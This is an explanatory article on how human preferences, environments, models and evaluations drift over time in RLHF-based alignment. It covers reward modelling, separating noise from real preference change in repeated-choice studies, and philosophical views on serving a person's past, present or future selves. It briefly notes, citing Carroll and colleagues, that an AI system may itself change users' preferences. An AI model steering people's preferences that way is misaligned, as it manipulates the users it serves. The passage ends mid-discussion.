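# Changing preferences and environments in AI alignment: how the target moves and how often to re-measure it

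## What can change: the people, the setting, the system or the test

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Nobody can write out in code everything that people want from an assistant, so developers show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train the system to produce more answers like the preferred ones. They then test the system against further human judgements or a fixed set of questions. People, tasks and software keep changing after these preferences, judgements and questions are recorded. A *non-stationary objective* is a target for training or evaluation that changes over time, so the same behaviour can be right at one date and wrong at another.

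### How comparisons train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs in place of people. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

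For InstructGPT, an early system of this kind, OpenAI hired 40 contractors and collected their rankings of model outputs on about 33,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict which output the contractors would prefer.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcomes of pairwise comparisons. Give each answer a score r. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is then:

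P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 73%. Only the difference counts, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. A difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training uses the formula in reverse. Humans supply the choices, and an algorithm searches for scores that make those choices probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the human's choice. It is 0.31 if the human picked A and 1.31 if the human picked B, in which case the algorithm raises B's score and lowers A's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns that the resulting model is a proxy, not an absolute measuring device. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives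 a reason: annotators choose under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

Developers then use the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the answers move away from those of an earlier reference model, because a language model trained only to raise its score can end up writing nonsense. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this last stage. The contractors' earlier judgements affected it only through the reward model, and they were not updated after the contractors gave them.

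Evaluations use much the same kind of data. One common score is the win rate, which is how often raters prefer one system's answers to another's. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Another score is the approval rate, the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. Benchmarks instead compare a system's answers with a fixed key or score them by a fixed rule.

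### Where the assumption of fixed preferences comes in

The function r(x, y) gives the reward that answer y deserves when the prompt is x. It is *stationary*, meaning that the same answer to the same prompt deserves the same reward whenever it is judged. A time-dependent objective needs another index, r_t(x, y), where t is the date of the judgement. If a user likes long explanations in March but finds them tedious by September, r_t has fallen for the same prompt and the same long answer.

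Standard training treats preferences as fixed in two steps. When developers fit the reward model, they pool comparisons from different dates and fit one set of scores to all of them. When they train the language model, they keep the reward model fixed and maximise its score. This habit comes from older reinforcement learning, where the goal was to win a game or reduce a machine's energy use. Lambert writes that rewards in those settings are "assumed to be stable and determinative", whereas human preferences drift constantly.

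Suppose a reward model is trained on pooled comparisons, half from a time when people favoured detailed answers over short ones by a score difference of 1, and half from a later time when they favoured short answers by the same margin. Raters chose the detailed answer 73% of the time in the first half and 27% in the second, or 50% overall, so the single score difference that fits best is zero. The reward model now scores the two styles equally, which matches raters' preferences at neither date. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem that changes of preference over time appear as label noise in a stationary model. This also affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, because its implicit reward has no date either. The paper's remedy begins by attaching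 a date to every comparison and replacing r(x, y) with a time-dependent reward. Son and colleagues simulated the drift in their experiments, partly by switching the reward model that labelled the data, so their results bear on how drift affects training but not on how much drift real records contain.

On the interpretation in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), developers who use a frozen reward model learn a person's reward function as it was at some initial time, then train the system to maximise that function over everything that follows.

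Researchers had identified this problem before either paper appeared. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) noted that human preferences depend on context and "evolve over time". They gave this as one reason a reward function represents an individual's values badly, and they classed that difficulty as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. In an appendix, however, they call this a marginal case and accept that better models of people would help in practice. A reward function indexed by date is a better model in that sense, although someone must still collect judgements at the later dates.

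### Changed inputs and changed judgements

Statisticians distinguish two ways data can shift. Let X be the input and Y the judgement on it. Their joint distribution is the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), the judgement given the input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, uses *covariate shift* for a change in P(X) alone and *concept drift* for a change in P(Y|X) alone. Usage varies, however, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution.

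*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions about its customers from socio-economic data. The customer base changes over the years, and so do the inputs. The paper calls this *pure covariate drift* if the correct prediction for any given customer stays the same. For an assistant, this would mean that users send more legal questions and fewer requests for poems, while raters judge each answer as they did before. The average approval rate can still fall a long way because the mix of requests has changed.

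### Four things that can move

An assistant needs a finer division, because its own answers are part of what people judge. Let P_t(x) be the share of prompt x among the prompts that users send at time t, π_t(y|x) the probability that the system replies with y, and q_t(x, y) the share of raters who approve of that reply. Then, summing over all prompts and replies:

approval at time t = Σ P_t(x) · π_t(y|x) · q_t(x, y)

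What people want enters through q. *Preference drift* is a lasting change in what a person or population prefers, as distinct from a passing inconsistency in their answers. Son and colleagues list new information, social influence, cultural trends and a changed population among its causes. A population's preferences can change when different people join it, even if no individual's preferences do. The AI system itself may sometimes change people's preferences, and Carroll and colleagues' paper focuses on this possibility.

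*Environment drift* is a change in the tasks, users, tools or social norms that a deployed system meets. In 2022, 45.6% of the prompts in the InstructGPT comparison data asked for a piece of generated text and 8.4% were chat. An evaluation with those weights would be a poor fit for an assistant that now mostly carries out tasks with tools. The setting changes P most visibly, but it can also change q. A reply that quotes last year's tax threshold was right last year and is wrong now, although the user wanted the correct figure both times. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) therefore gives the social environment its own variable, separate from the user's values, and lets that environment change through both slow drift and sudden shocks.

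The system changes whenever the developer releases a new version, and it can also change between releases. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an assistant with memory can continuously adapt its model of the user, so two people using the same version may be talking to systems that behave differently. During training, the language model also begins to produce answers unlike those on which the reward model was trained. Casper and colleagues observe that the reward model tends to be inaccurate on these answers. Its scores can therefore become less accurate even if nobody's preferences change.

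The test can change too. Evaluators replace raters, rewrite instructions and redesign screens, and fixed benchmarks become less informative over time. Rating scales also vary. Lambert shows a five-point scale that allows ties and an eight-point scale that does not. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups changing human values, the social environment and AI capabilities under "temporal dynamics" but leaves out the measuring instrument. The nearest formal treatment is in an appendix where Casper and colleagues revise the usual model of feedback to use separate symbols for the people who help produce the examples, the people who judge them, and the context in which each group works.

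### When approval falls from 80% to 72%

In an invented example, raters approve of 80% of an assistant's answers to a sample of users' prompts in January, but only 72% in September. Over the summer, the assistant's developer released a new version, its customers changed, and the firm that supplies the raters hired new staff.

Suppose the company kept the January prompts, the January answers and a working copy of the January model. It can then change one thing at a time. First, it gives the January answers to the September raters. The prompts and answers are the same, so any difference in the ratings beyond chance comes from a change in judgement. Next, it runs the January model on September prompts to isolate the change in inputs. Finally, it runs the September model on January prompts to isolate the effect of the update.

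| Model | Prompts | Raters | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | January | 80% |
| January | January | September | 75% |
| January | September | September | 73% |
| September | January | September | 74% |
| September | September | September | 72% |

On these figures, the change in judgement accounts for five points of the fall, the new prompts for two and the new model for one. In other cases the separate effects may not sum to the total. If both mixed runs had scored 75%, with the last row still at 72%, neither the update nor the new prompts would have done harm alone. The update would have damaged answers only to the kinds of prompt that had become common.

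With 1,000 independent ratings in each row, the standard error of a difference between two rows is about two percentage points, so a five-point fall is probably real, but a one-point fall could easily be chance. The company would need roughly 15,000 ratings a row to put a one-point difference two standard errors from zero, or fewer if it compares answers to the same prompts. For the replay, a working copy of the January model must include whatever the assistant remembered about each user at the time. Old prompts also do not always fit a new model, because in a long conversation the user's second message depends on the first reply.

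The five-point drop is still ambiguous. Suppose strict raters approve of 65% of the stored answers and lenient raters approve of 85%. In January the pool was three-quarters lenient, which gives an approval rate of 80%. In September it is half lenient and half strict, which gives 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the pool had stayed the same and everyone in it had become a little harder to please, re-rating the stored answers would also give 75%.

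To separate them, the company has to bring back January's raters, under January's instructions, and compare their ratings with those of the new raters. If the returning raters still approve of 80%, the change came from the pool or the instructions. If their approval has also fallen to 75%, the raters themselves judge differently, and the company should next check whether some of the stored answers have become out of date. Ouyang and colleagues compared raters at a single date and found that labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This gives some reassurance about replacing one contractor with another, but little about wider populations, on which Ouyang and colleagues call for more work.

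### Three operations called recalibration

*Recalibration* means bringing a system or test back into line with its target, and the word covers three operations. (In another common usage, a "calibrated" model is one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right.) The company can measure again by collecting fresh judgements, which updates what it knows but leaves the model and the test unchanged. It can retrain the model, usually by adding recent comparisons to the reward model's data and adjusting the language model to the new scores. Or it can rebuild the test with new prompts, raters or instructions. After a rebuild, a score of 78% on the new version means little beside 72% on the old one until someone runs both versions on the same model.

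The right fix depends on what changed. If the five points came from a stricter pool of raters, retraining would only fit the assistant to the company's choice of raters. The company should instead repair the test by deciding which mix of raters represents its users. If returning raters now want something different, the test is working and the model needs training on new comparisons. The two points from new prompts may call for both training on the new tasks and reweighting the test to match their current share of use.

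## Telling a changed preference from a noisy answer

Suppose a rater approves an answer in January, then rejects the same answer to the same prompt in September. If one of those judgements was a slip, the company should collect more ratings and average them. But if she has changed her mind, averaging mixes an outdated judgement with a current one.

### Four reasons for a different answer

*Response instability* is how often the same person answers the same question differently on different occasions, whatever the cause. One cause is *noise*, meaning random error in giving the answer while the person's preference stays the same. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020), a paper on how people choose between gambles, gives the examples of misreading the information, misremembering it and pressing the wrong button.

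A *context effect* occurs when the way of asking changes the answer. In 1971 the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed how people's preferences between lotteries reversed when they evaluated the lotteries in two different ways. Birnbaum (2013) traces the error models described below to their paper.

People may also form a preference while they answer. Someone who has never thought about who should get a donated kidney may have no view at first and work one out over the first twenty cases. Even familiar choices can change. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* describes an experiment in which people saw some pairs of snacks twice in one session. They were more likely to repeat their choice when the two presentations were close together.

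Finally, the person may have had one preference, adopted another and kept it. This lasting change is what preference drift means for an individual.

A single changed answer looks the same in all four cases. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical doctor who says one day that hospitals should share resources equally. The next day, although nothing relevant has changed, the doctor says resources should go where they treat the most patients. Anyone who asked only once would have recorded one of these answers as the doctor's view.

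### How much disagreement noise can produce

Suppose a question has two options, and each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. "Wrong" here means that the answer fails to match the person's own preference. Two answers disagree if the first is wrong and the second right, or the other way round. Each of these has probability e(1 − e), so:

P(disagree) = 2e(1 − e)

An error rate e of about 5.3% is enough to produce 10% disagreement, because 2e(1 − e) = 2 × 0.053 × 0.947, or about 0.10. Someone who gets one answer in nineteen wrong will therefore contradict herself about one time in ten, even if her preference never changes. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, use the same formula to infer an error rate of 20% from 32% disagreement.

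The Bradley-Terry model also predicts that raters with fixed preferences will often contradict themselves. If two answers' scores differ by 1, a rater has a 73% chance of picking the better answer each time, so if she judges the pair twice, she will contradict herself 39% of the time. If the scores differ by 3, she will contradict herself about 9% of the time.

Birnbaum and Bahra use two invented people, Jane and Joe, to show why the pattern of someone's answers matters as well as how often they give each one. Each answers 20 blocks of questions, and each block contains two versions of the same choice between two gambles. One gamble is better because it offers at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. Jane picks the worse gamble in 33% of her choices and Joe in 30%.

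Jane's two answers contradict each other in 9 of the 20 blocks, which implies an error rate of 34%. At that rate, she should pick the worse gamble both times in about 2.3 blocks by accident, and she does so in 2, so noise explains her record. Joe contradicts himself in only 4 blocks, which implies an error rate of 11%. He should pick the worse gamble both times in an average of about 0.25 blocks by accident, but he does so in 4. He must have preferred the worse gamble for part of the experiment, and Birnbaum and Bahra suggest that he may have learned to choose the better one as the experiment went on.

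### Asking twice in one session

This method requires asking each question at least twice in a session. Birnbaum and Wan assume, as a simplification, that a person's true preference does not change during a brief session, so they treat any contradiction within it as error. The preference may change between sessions.

Let c be the probability that a person's true preference on a question differs between two sessions. If it has changed, the two answers disagree when both are right or both are wrong. Combining this with the case of no change gives:

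P(disagree between sessions) = 2e(1 − e) + c(1 − 2e)²

If W is the rate at which people contradict themselves within a session and B is the rate between sessions, the share of preferences that changed is c = (B − W) / (1 − 2W). For example, if W is 10% and B is 14%, c is 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%. A company that treated all 14% as change would overstate the amount of change almost threefold.

The estimate can be too high or too low. People who recognise a repeated question may copy their earlier answer, which makes W too low and c too high. If preferences move within a session, as they did in the snack experiment, W is too high and c too low. A bad mood may affect all of Tuesday's answers and be gone by Thursday. It adds to B but not to W, so it counts as change even though it was temporary.

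The time between sessions also helps distinguish a changed preference from a noisy answer. Birnbaum and Wan report that in earlier experiments people reversed fewer preferences between sessions close together than between sessions far apart. Independent errors at a constant rate would produce as many reversals over a short gap as over a long one. Birnbaum and Wan explain the pattern with a model in which preferences drift gradually, though they acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to treat variable choices.

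### Kidney choices over two weeks

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for noise and change in the kind of data developers use to align AI systems. They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, years of life to be gained, number of child dependents and past violent crimes.

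Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients to make the repeats hard to recognise. They asked participants to complete five sessions with up to three days between them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, over a period of up to two weeks. Only 132 completed all five, which took about eight days on average.

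Participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. These percentages are shares of single answers, so they should be compared with e, not 2e(1 − e). If they were pure error rates, two answers from the same person would disagree about 11% to 32% of the time. Noise alone could account for the whole range. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated pair twice per session, which would have allowed a test for change beyond noise. But they pool repeats within and between sessions into one figure, so the excess can't be calculated from it.

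They argue that the instability is more than random noise because it was higher on difficult pairs, among participants who weighed more features and, to a lesser extent, among those who took longer. This is good evidence that errors are not spread evenly, but weak evidence that preferences changed, since the Bradley-Terry model predicts more contradictory answers when two options have similar scores, even if those scores are fixed. The measure of difficulty is also biased toward finding more instability on difficult pairs, because it relies on weights fitted to each person's other answers. Erratic answers shrink those weights, so every pair looks difficult for an erratic person.

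An earlier, smaller study by Boerstler and colleagues, an overlapping group of researchers, avoids the last problem by putting everyone's weights on a common scale. Answers were still less stable when the choice was close. The researchers analysed 19 of 30 recruits in one experiment and 52 of 82 in another, over up to ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger experiment, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

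Accidental choices explain little of this instability. Participants in the larger experiment had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste is not a good explanation either, because unstable answers took longer. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for stable ones. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some participants may have been indifferent between the patients. In that case, their answers would vary even though their preference stayed the same.

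For comparison, Boerstler and colleagues cite work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their answer to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. An error in either of the two answers can produce a reversal, so errors in about 4% to 11% of answers would be enough to explain these rates.

### Whether people changed how they decide

Keswani and colleagues also used the pairs that did not repeat. They fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's 60 answers from each session, then checked how often a participant's models from two sessions made the same prediction on 10,000 random pairs, after correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but only weakly. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.12, so time accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation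 in the ranks. This is still better evidence of change than the 6% to 20%, because noise at a constant rate would not make agreement fall with time.

The level of agreement between sessions is harder to interpret. Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who applied one fixed rule without error. Models fitted to different sessions from the same simulated participant agreed only 88% to 90% of the time on average, because 60 answers are too few to recover the rule exactly. For real participants, the averages were 80% to 85%. Boerstler and colleagues take the difference as evidence that people changed how they decided, but someone who kept to one rule and sometimes made mistakes would also show lower agreement than the simulated participants. A fairer simulation would include errors at the rate seen in the repeated pairs.

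Keswani and colleagues looked for different kinds of change by splitting their participants at the median twice, once by the stability of their answers and once by the stability of their fitted models.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, after starting with more features |
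| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and changed their weights a lot |

A median split labels about half the participants unstable on each measure, however stable they are overall, so the group sizes do not show how common change is. The measure of changing weights adds up the differences from one session to the next and cannot go down, so noise alone would make it rise.

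The trend in the first two groups is ambiguous as well. People may have simplified their decisions because they had worked out what mattered to them, or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to tell which from choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons. But self-reports have problems too. Participants in the two groups with stable answers named more features as important than their choices seemed to depend on.

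### Errors that grow after training

The researchers then trained models to predict the participants' choices. A small neural network based on the Bradley-Terry model, trained separately for each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the group that was unstable on both measures than in the group that was stable on both. For GPT-2, an older language model trained on everyone's data together, the difference was 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the small network in every group. Some of the gap is unavoidable. If 20% of a person's answers don't match her preferences, even a perfect model of her preferences will fail to predict those answers.

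Keswani and colleagues also trained models on one session and tested them on the later ones. In the group that was unstable on both measures, error increased with the number of queries since training for models trained on sessions 1, 3 and 4. The result for session 2 just missed statistical significance. The increase was modest. In the regression for models trained on session 1, error starts at about 24% and rises by roughly three percentage points for each tenfold increase in queries, assuming the regression uses a natural logarithm.

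Constant noise would add the same amount of error at every date, so a rising error rate suggests that either the preferences or the amount of noise changed. Participants who grow tired or bored make more mistakes in later sessions, so any model will predict those sessions less well. Training a model on the last session and testing it on earlier ones would help to separate the two explanations. If preferences had drifted, error should also be higher for sessions further back in time, whereas if participants had become careless, their earliest answers should be the easiest to predict.

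The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and transplant doctors might behave differently. The analysis excludes more than two-thirds of participants, mostly because they did not complete enough valid sessions. The study also covers only days, and Keswani and colleagues expect preferences may change more over longer periods.

### Whether changes last for years

Two measurements cannot distinguish a passing mood from a lasting change. Three can, if enough people answer. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey, which between 2006 and 2014 interviewed groups of US adults three times each over four years. They compared two accounts of how a person's answer y at time t comes about:

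settled dispositions: y_t = U + v_t

active updating: y_t = y_(t−1) + v_t

U is the person's settled level and v_t is whatever influences the answer on that occasion. In the first account the influence disappears by the next interview, while in the second it becomes part of the starting point for the next answer. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

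predicted y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. If people return to a settled level, the first and second answers predict the third equally well and φ is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer predicts it better and φ moves towards 1.

One of the 183 items asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all the changes were noise or passing moods, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should give the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

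That figure is probably about half the true number, because it counts people who really changed among those expected to split evenly. If L people changed for good and half of the others kept their new answer by chance, then L + (257 − L)/2 = 147, so L is 37. This is 1.6% of the sample, still a small share of the 11% who initially changed their answer.

Using their own method, Kiley and Vaisey find lasting change in less than 1% of the sample on most items and in no more than 5% on any. They find no evidence of it for 75 items. Where they do find it, it is somewhat more common among young people. On a few items, including general trust in other people and whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, the evidence of lasting change disappears after age 30.

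Some of the exceptions reflect changes in the world. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of any item, but strong evidence of lasting change appeared only among people interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews. This is environment drift, because the same question then referred to a different government.

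The method can miss lasting change because random error pulls φ towards 0.5. It also misses change when everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, because the constant α absorbs the movement. Four years may also be too short. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, draws on six long-running panel studies and points to growing evidence that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement partly to researchers asking whether people change and not how much. A person can have a settled view in most years and still revise it after becoming a parent.

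### Change between generations

In 1972, more than 40% of US adults supported a law against interracial marriage, as Kiley and Vaisey recount. Three decades later the view was so rare that the survey dropped the question. Much of this kind of change comes from *cohort replacement*, in which older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Suppose 2% of adults die each year and new adults replace them, and 70% of the new adults hold a view that 30% of the dead held. Support rises by 0.8 percentage points a year, or eight points in a decade, although nobody has changed their mind.

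Two recent shifts in US opinion seem to have happened in different ways. Many individuals changed their views on gay marriage during the years of the survey, while political leaders were publicly changing theirs. Support for legal marijuana also grew, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute this mainly to cohort replacement, in which younger people with different views replace older ones. The difference affects which raters a company needs when it re-measures preferences for its assistant. Asking the same raters again would reveal individual changes of mind, but detecting cohort replacement requires new raters from the younger cohort. An assistant's users can also turn over much faster than a country's population.

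### The gap between two weeks and two years

The kidney experiments cover gaps of up to about two weeks, and the General Social Survey interviews were two years apart. None of the studies described here covers the months in between. The survey results suggest that developers rarely need to re-measure deep political and moral attitudes every month unless events disturb them. Preferences about the length or tone of an answer might change faster, but none of the studies measured what people want from an AI's answers, so they don't show how fast.

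A company could distinguish changed preferences from noisy answers by asking raters the same questions twice in one session and again after a month, three months and a year. Suppose error produces 10% disagreement within a session, and 2% of raters switch their true preference on each two-way question every month, in either direction. Disagreement with the first session would be about 12% after one month, 15% after three and 25% after a year. If preferences only fluctuated around a stable level, disagreement would rise at first and then level off.

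The small early differences take much more data to detect than the later ones. The company would need about 3,000 independent pairs of answers within a session, and as many across the month, to put the first month's increase two standard errors from zero. It would need only about 50 of each for the increase after a year.

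## Whether to serve a person's past, present or future preferences

Suppose repeated questions show that a user has changed her mind and kept to the new view. An AI system could keep serving the preference she had when developers trained the system, switch to the one she has now, or act on the one she will probably have in ten years. More measurement can't settle which one the system should serve, because all three preferences are hers.

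### The argument for following current preferences

The argument for updating is short:

1. People have authority over their own lives.
2. At any time, that authority belongs to the person as they are then.
3. So when someone's preferences change, an AI that serves them should change with them.

Serving present preferences works well for ordinary requests. If a user once liked long explanations but now finds them tedious, her past requests are no reason to keep giving them. Promises, relapses, conversions and life-changing choices are harder cases.

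Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. If he opts in, he can't reverse the decision. He wants to opt in, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. If all authority belongs to the present self, the retired Fernando can complain that somebody else signed away his income. But the younger Fernando was the present self when he signed, and authority over one's own life includes the power to limit what one may do later. That power conflicts with giving all authority to the present self.

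In a related example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals arranges to give away the land he will inherit. He makes his wife promise not to undo this, even if he later asks her to. A user could ask an AI assistant to make the same kind of promise. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) holds that a past commitment binds a person less as the psychological connections between their earlier and later selves weaken. An assistant that applied this view would need a way to measure how much its user had changed and a threshold at which the promise lapsed.

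Suppose a woman who has stopped drinking tells her assistant never to order alcohol. Six months later, late at night, she tells it to order whisky. She has authority over her own life, but it isn't clear what she wants now, because she wants both to drink and to stay sober. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict at a single moment, so an assistant that obeys her latest request satisfies one layer of her present preferences and overrides another. It could instead wait a few days and ask again when she is sober.

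Religious conversion better supports the argument for serving present preferences. A man who has never been religious converts, asks his assistant to keep his Saturdays free and starts giving away a tenth of his income. Before converting, he would have called this a mistake, and he now thinks the same of his old life. If a person's earlier self had a veto, nobody could adopt or leave a religion. But his authority covers only his own life. If he asks the assistant to enrol his daughter in a religious school against her mother's wishes, his sincerity doesn't settle whether the assistant should do it.

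The argument helps least when the choice changes the chooser. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and the conservation job suits her. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but she would probably come to value conformity more and enjoy it. An assistant that follows her current preferences will recommend conservation. If she joins the police anyway, the same assistant will later tell her that she chose well. The present Aneri clearly has the right to decide, but that doesn't settle what a good adviser should recommend.

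### Parfit on desires people no longer have

Parfit asked whether people have any reason to satisfy desires they have lost. Suppose a man works for fifty years to save Venice and pays regularly into a fund for it, but then his taste in architecture changes and he stops caring. Throughout those years, he wanted the city saved whether or not he went on wanting it. If a life goes better the more its desires are satisfied, and it makes no difference when someone has a desire, fifty years of strong desire may outweigh anything he now wants to do with the money. In that case he should keep paying to save a city he no longer cares about, which is hard to believe.

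One answer is that he has changed his mind. If he now thinks Venice isn't worth saving, he can reasonably ignore a desire that rested on the opposite judgement. But people also lose desires without revising any judgement. Parfit's example is someone who wanted above all to be a poet when he was young. He no longer wants to, although he still thinks poetry is just as worthwhile. Few people would say he has a strong reason to write poems now.

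If past desires count for nothing because they are past, it is hard to explain why future desires should count fully, since they aren't present either. Parfit borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who loves risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. If he thinks those later values are worthless, he can't give them the same weight as the ideals he believes in now. Parfit concludes that a rational person must give priority to his present values and ideals. For desires that don't rest on values, Parfit argues that anyone who believes in lifelong self-interest must either honour past desires or find a new reason to honour future ones. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about.

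Parfit's conclusion doesn't transfer directly to an AI. The young man can't set aside his convictions when he acts, but an assistant can represent a user's values at twenty and at forty without holding either set. Because the assistant has no such convictions to be true to, the case for updating must rest on the user's authority.

Parfit also considers a sceptic who asks why a person should assume that his present values are more likely to be right than those he holds at other times. Parfit answers that this challenge, if it succeeds, supports giving equal weight to the values of other people who are as likely to be right. An AI that gave equal weight to a user's past, present and future values for this reason would need another reason to leave out everyone else's.

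### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes what a person values. Pettigrew's short article *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) gives parenthood and emigration as examples. Standard decision theory combines how likely each outcome is with how much the chooser values it, but in these cases the chooser's values may be different after the choice. Paul also objects that people often can't know their later values in advance, because someone who has never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her. An AI with reports from thousands of parents might predict her satisfaction better than she could, but if she relied on that prediction, she would be basing her decision on other people's experience.

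Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a collective of selves on whose behalf the current self decides. The value of an outcome is a weighted average:

value = α_past · U_past + α_present · U_present + α_future · U_future

Each U is a *utility*, a number for how much one self values the outcome, and the weights add up to 1. In Pettigrew's illustration, Aneri now gives police work 3 and conservation 5, as she did in the past. If she joins the police, her later self will give police work 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values won't change, so that option scores 5 whatever the weights. If the past gets no weight and the present gets weight α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α), or 10 − 7α. This is higher than conservation's 5 if α is below 5/7, or about 71%.

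| Past | Present | Future | Police | Conservation | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 5.8 | 5 | Police |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |

The present self has the same weight in the last two rows. Moving 20 points of weight from the future self to the past self reverses the choice.

Pettigrew argues that the current self owes future selves some weight because its decisions affect them, and may owe past selves some if they made sacrifices for it. Beyond that, he leaves people a lot of freedom to set the weights. But a developer who builds this method into an assistant has to choose a number, and choosing 60% rather than 80% would steer everyone in Aneri's position into the police.

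The utilities matter as much as the weights. Pettigrew describes police work as fitting Aneri's later values only "very slightly better" than conservation fits her current ones. If police work therefore has a utility of 6 for her later self instead of 10, the threshold for α drops from 5/7 to 1/3. All the utilities must be on one scale, and Pettigrew compares mixing scales to averaging some temperatures in Celsius with others in Fahrenheit. It is unclear how anyone could check that a 10 for the future Aneri means twice as much as a 5 for the present one.

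The answer can also depend on how finely someone describes the options. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a person is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If adopting is described only as becoming Sophie's parent, it has a value of 2 at every date, and not adopting has a value of 1. Pettigrew then divides the outcome of adopting according to whether Sophie is an introvert and what the parent will learn about this and come to value. With equal weights on three dates, the value of adopting falls to 0 and the recommendation changes to not adopting. He proposes describing each option in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. An AI would need to know what all these selves care about before it could advise the person.

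### Fairness over time

A weighted average lets a large gain for one self make up for a complete loss to another. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, consider a different rule for groups. They propose *temporal pluralism*, in which an AI system reflects different people's values at different times. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends who eat together often. After every ten dinners, an evaluator counts how often each friend has had their preferred type of restaurant. The score is the product of the counts from all the checkpoints, so it treats the same friend at two dates as two individuals.

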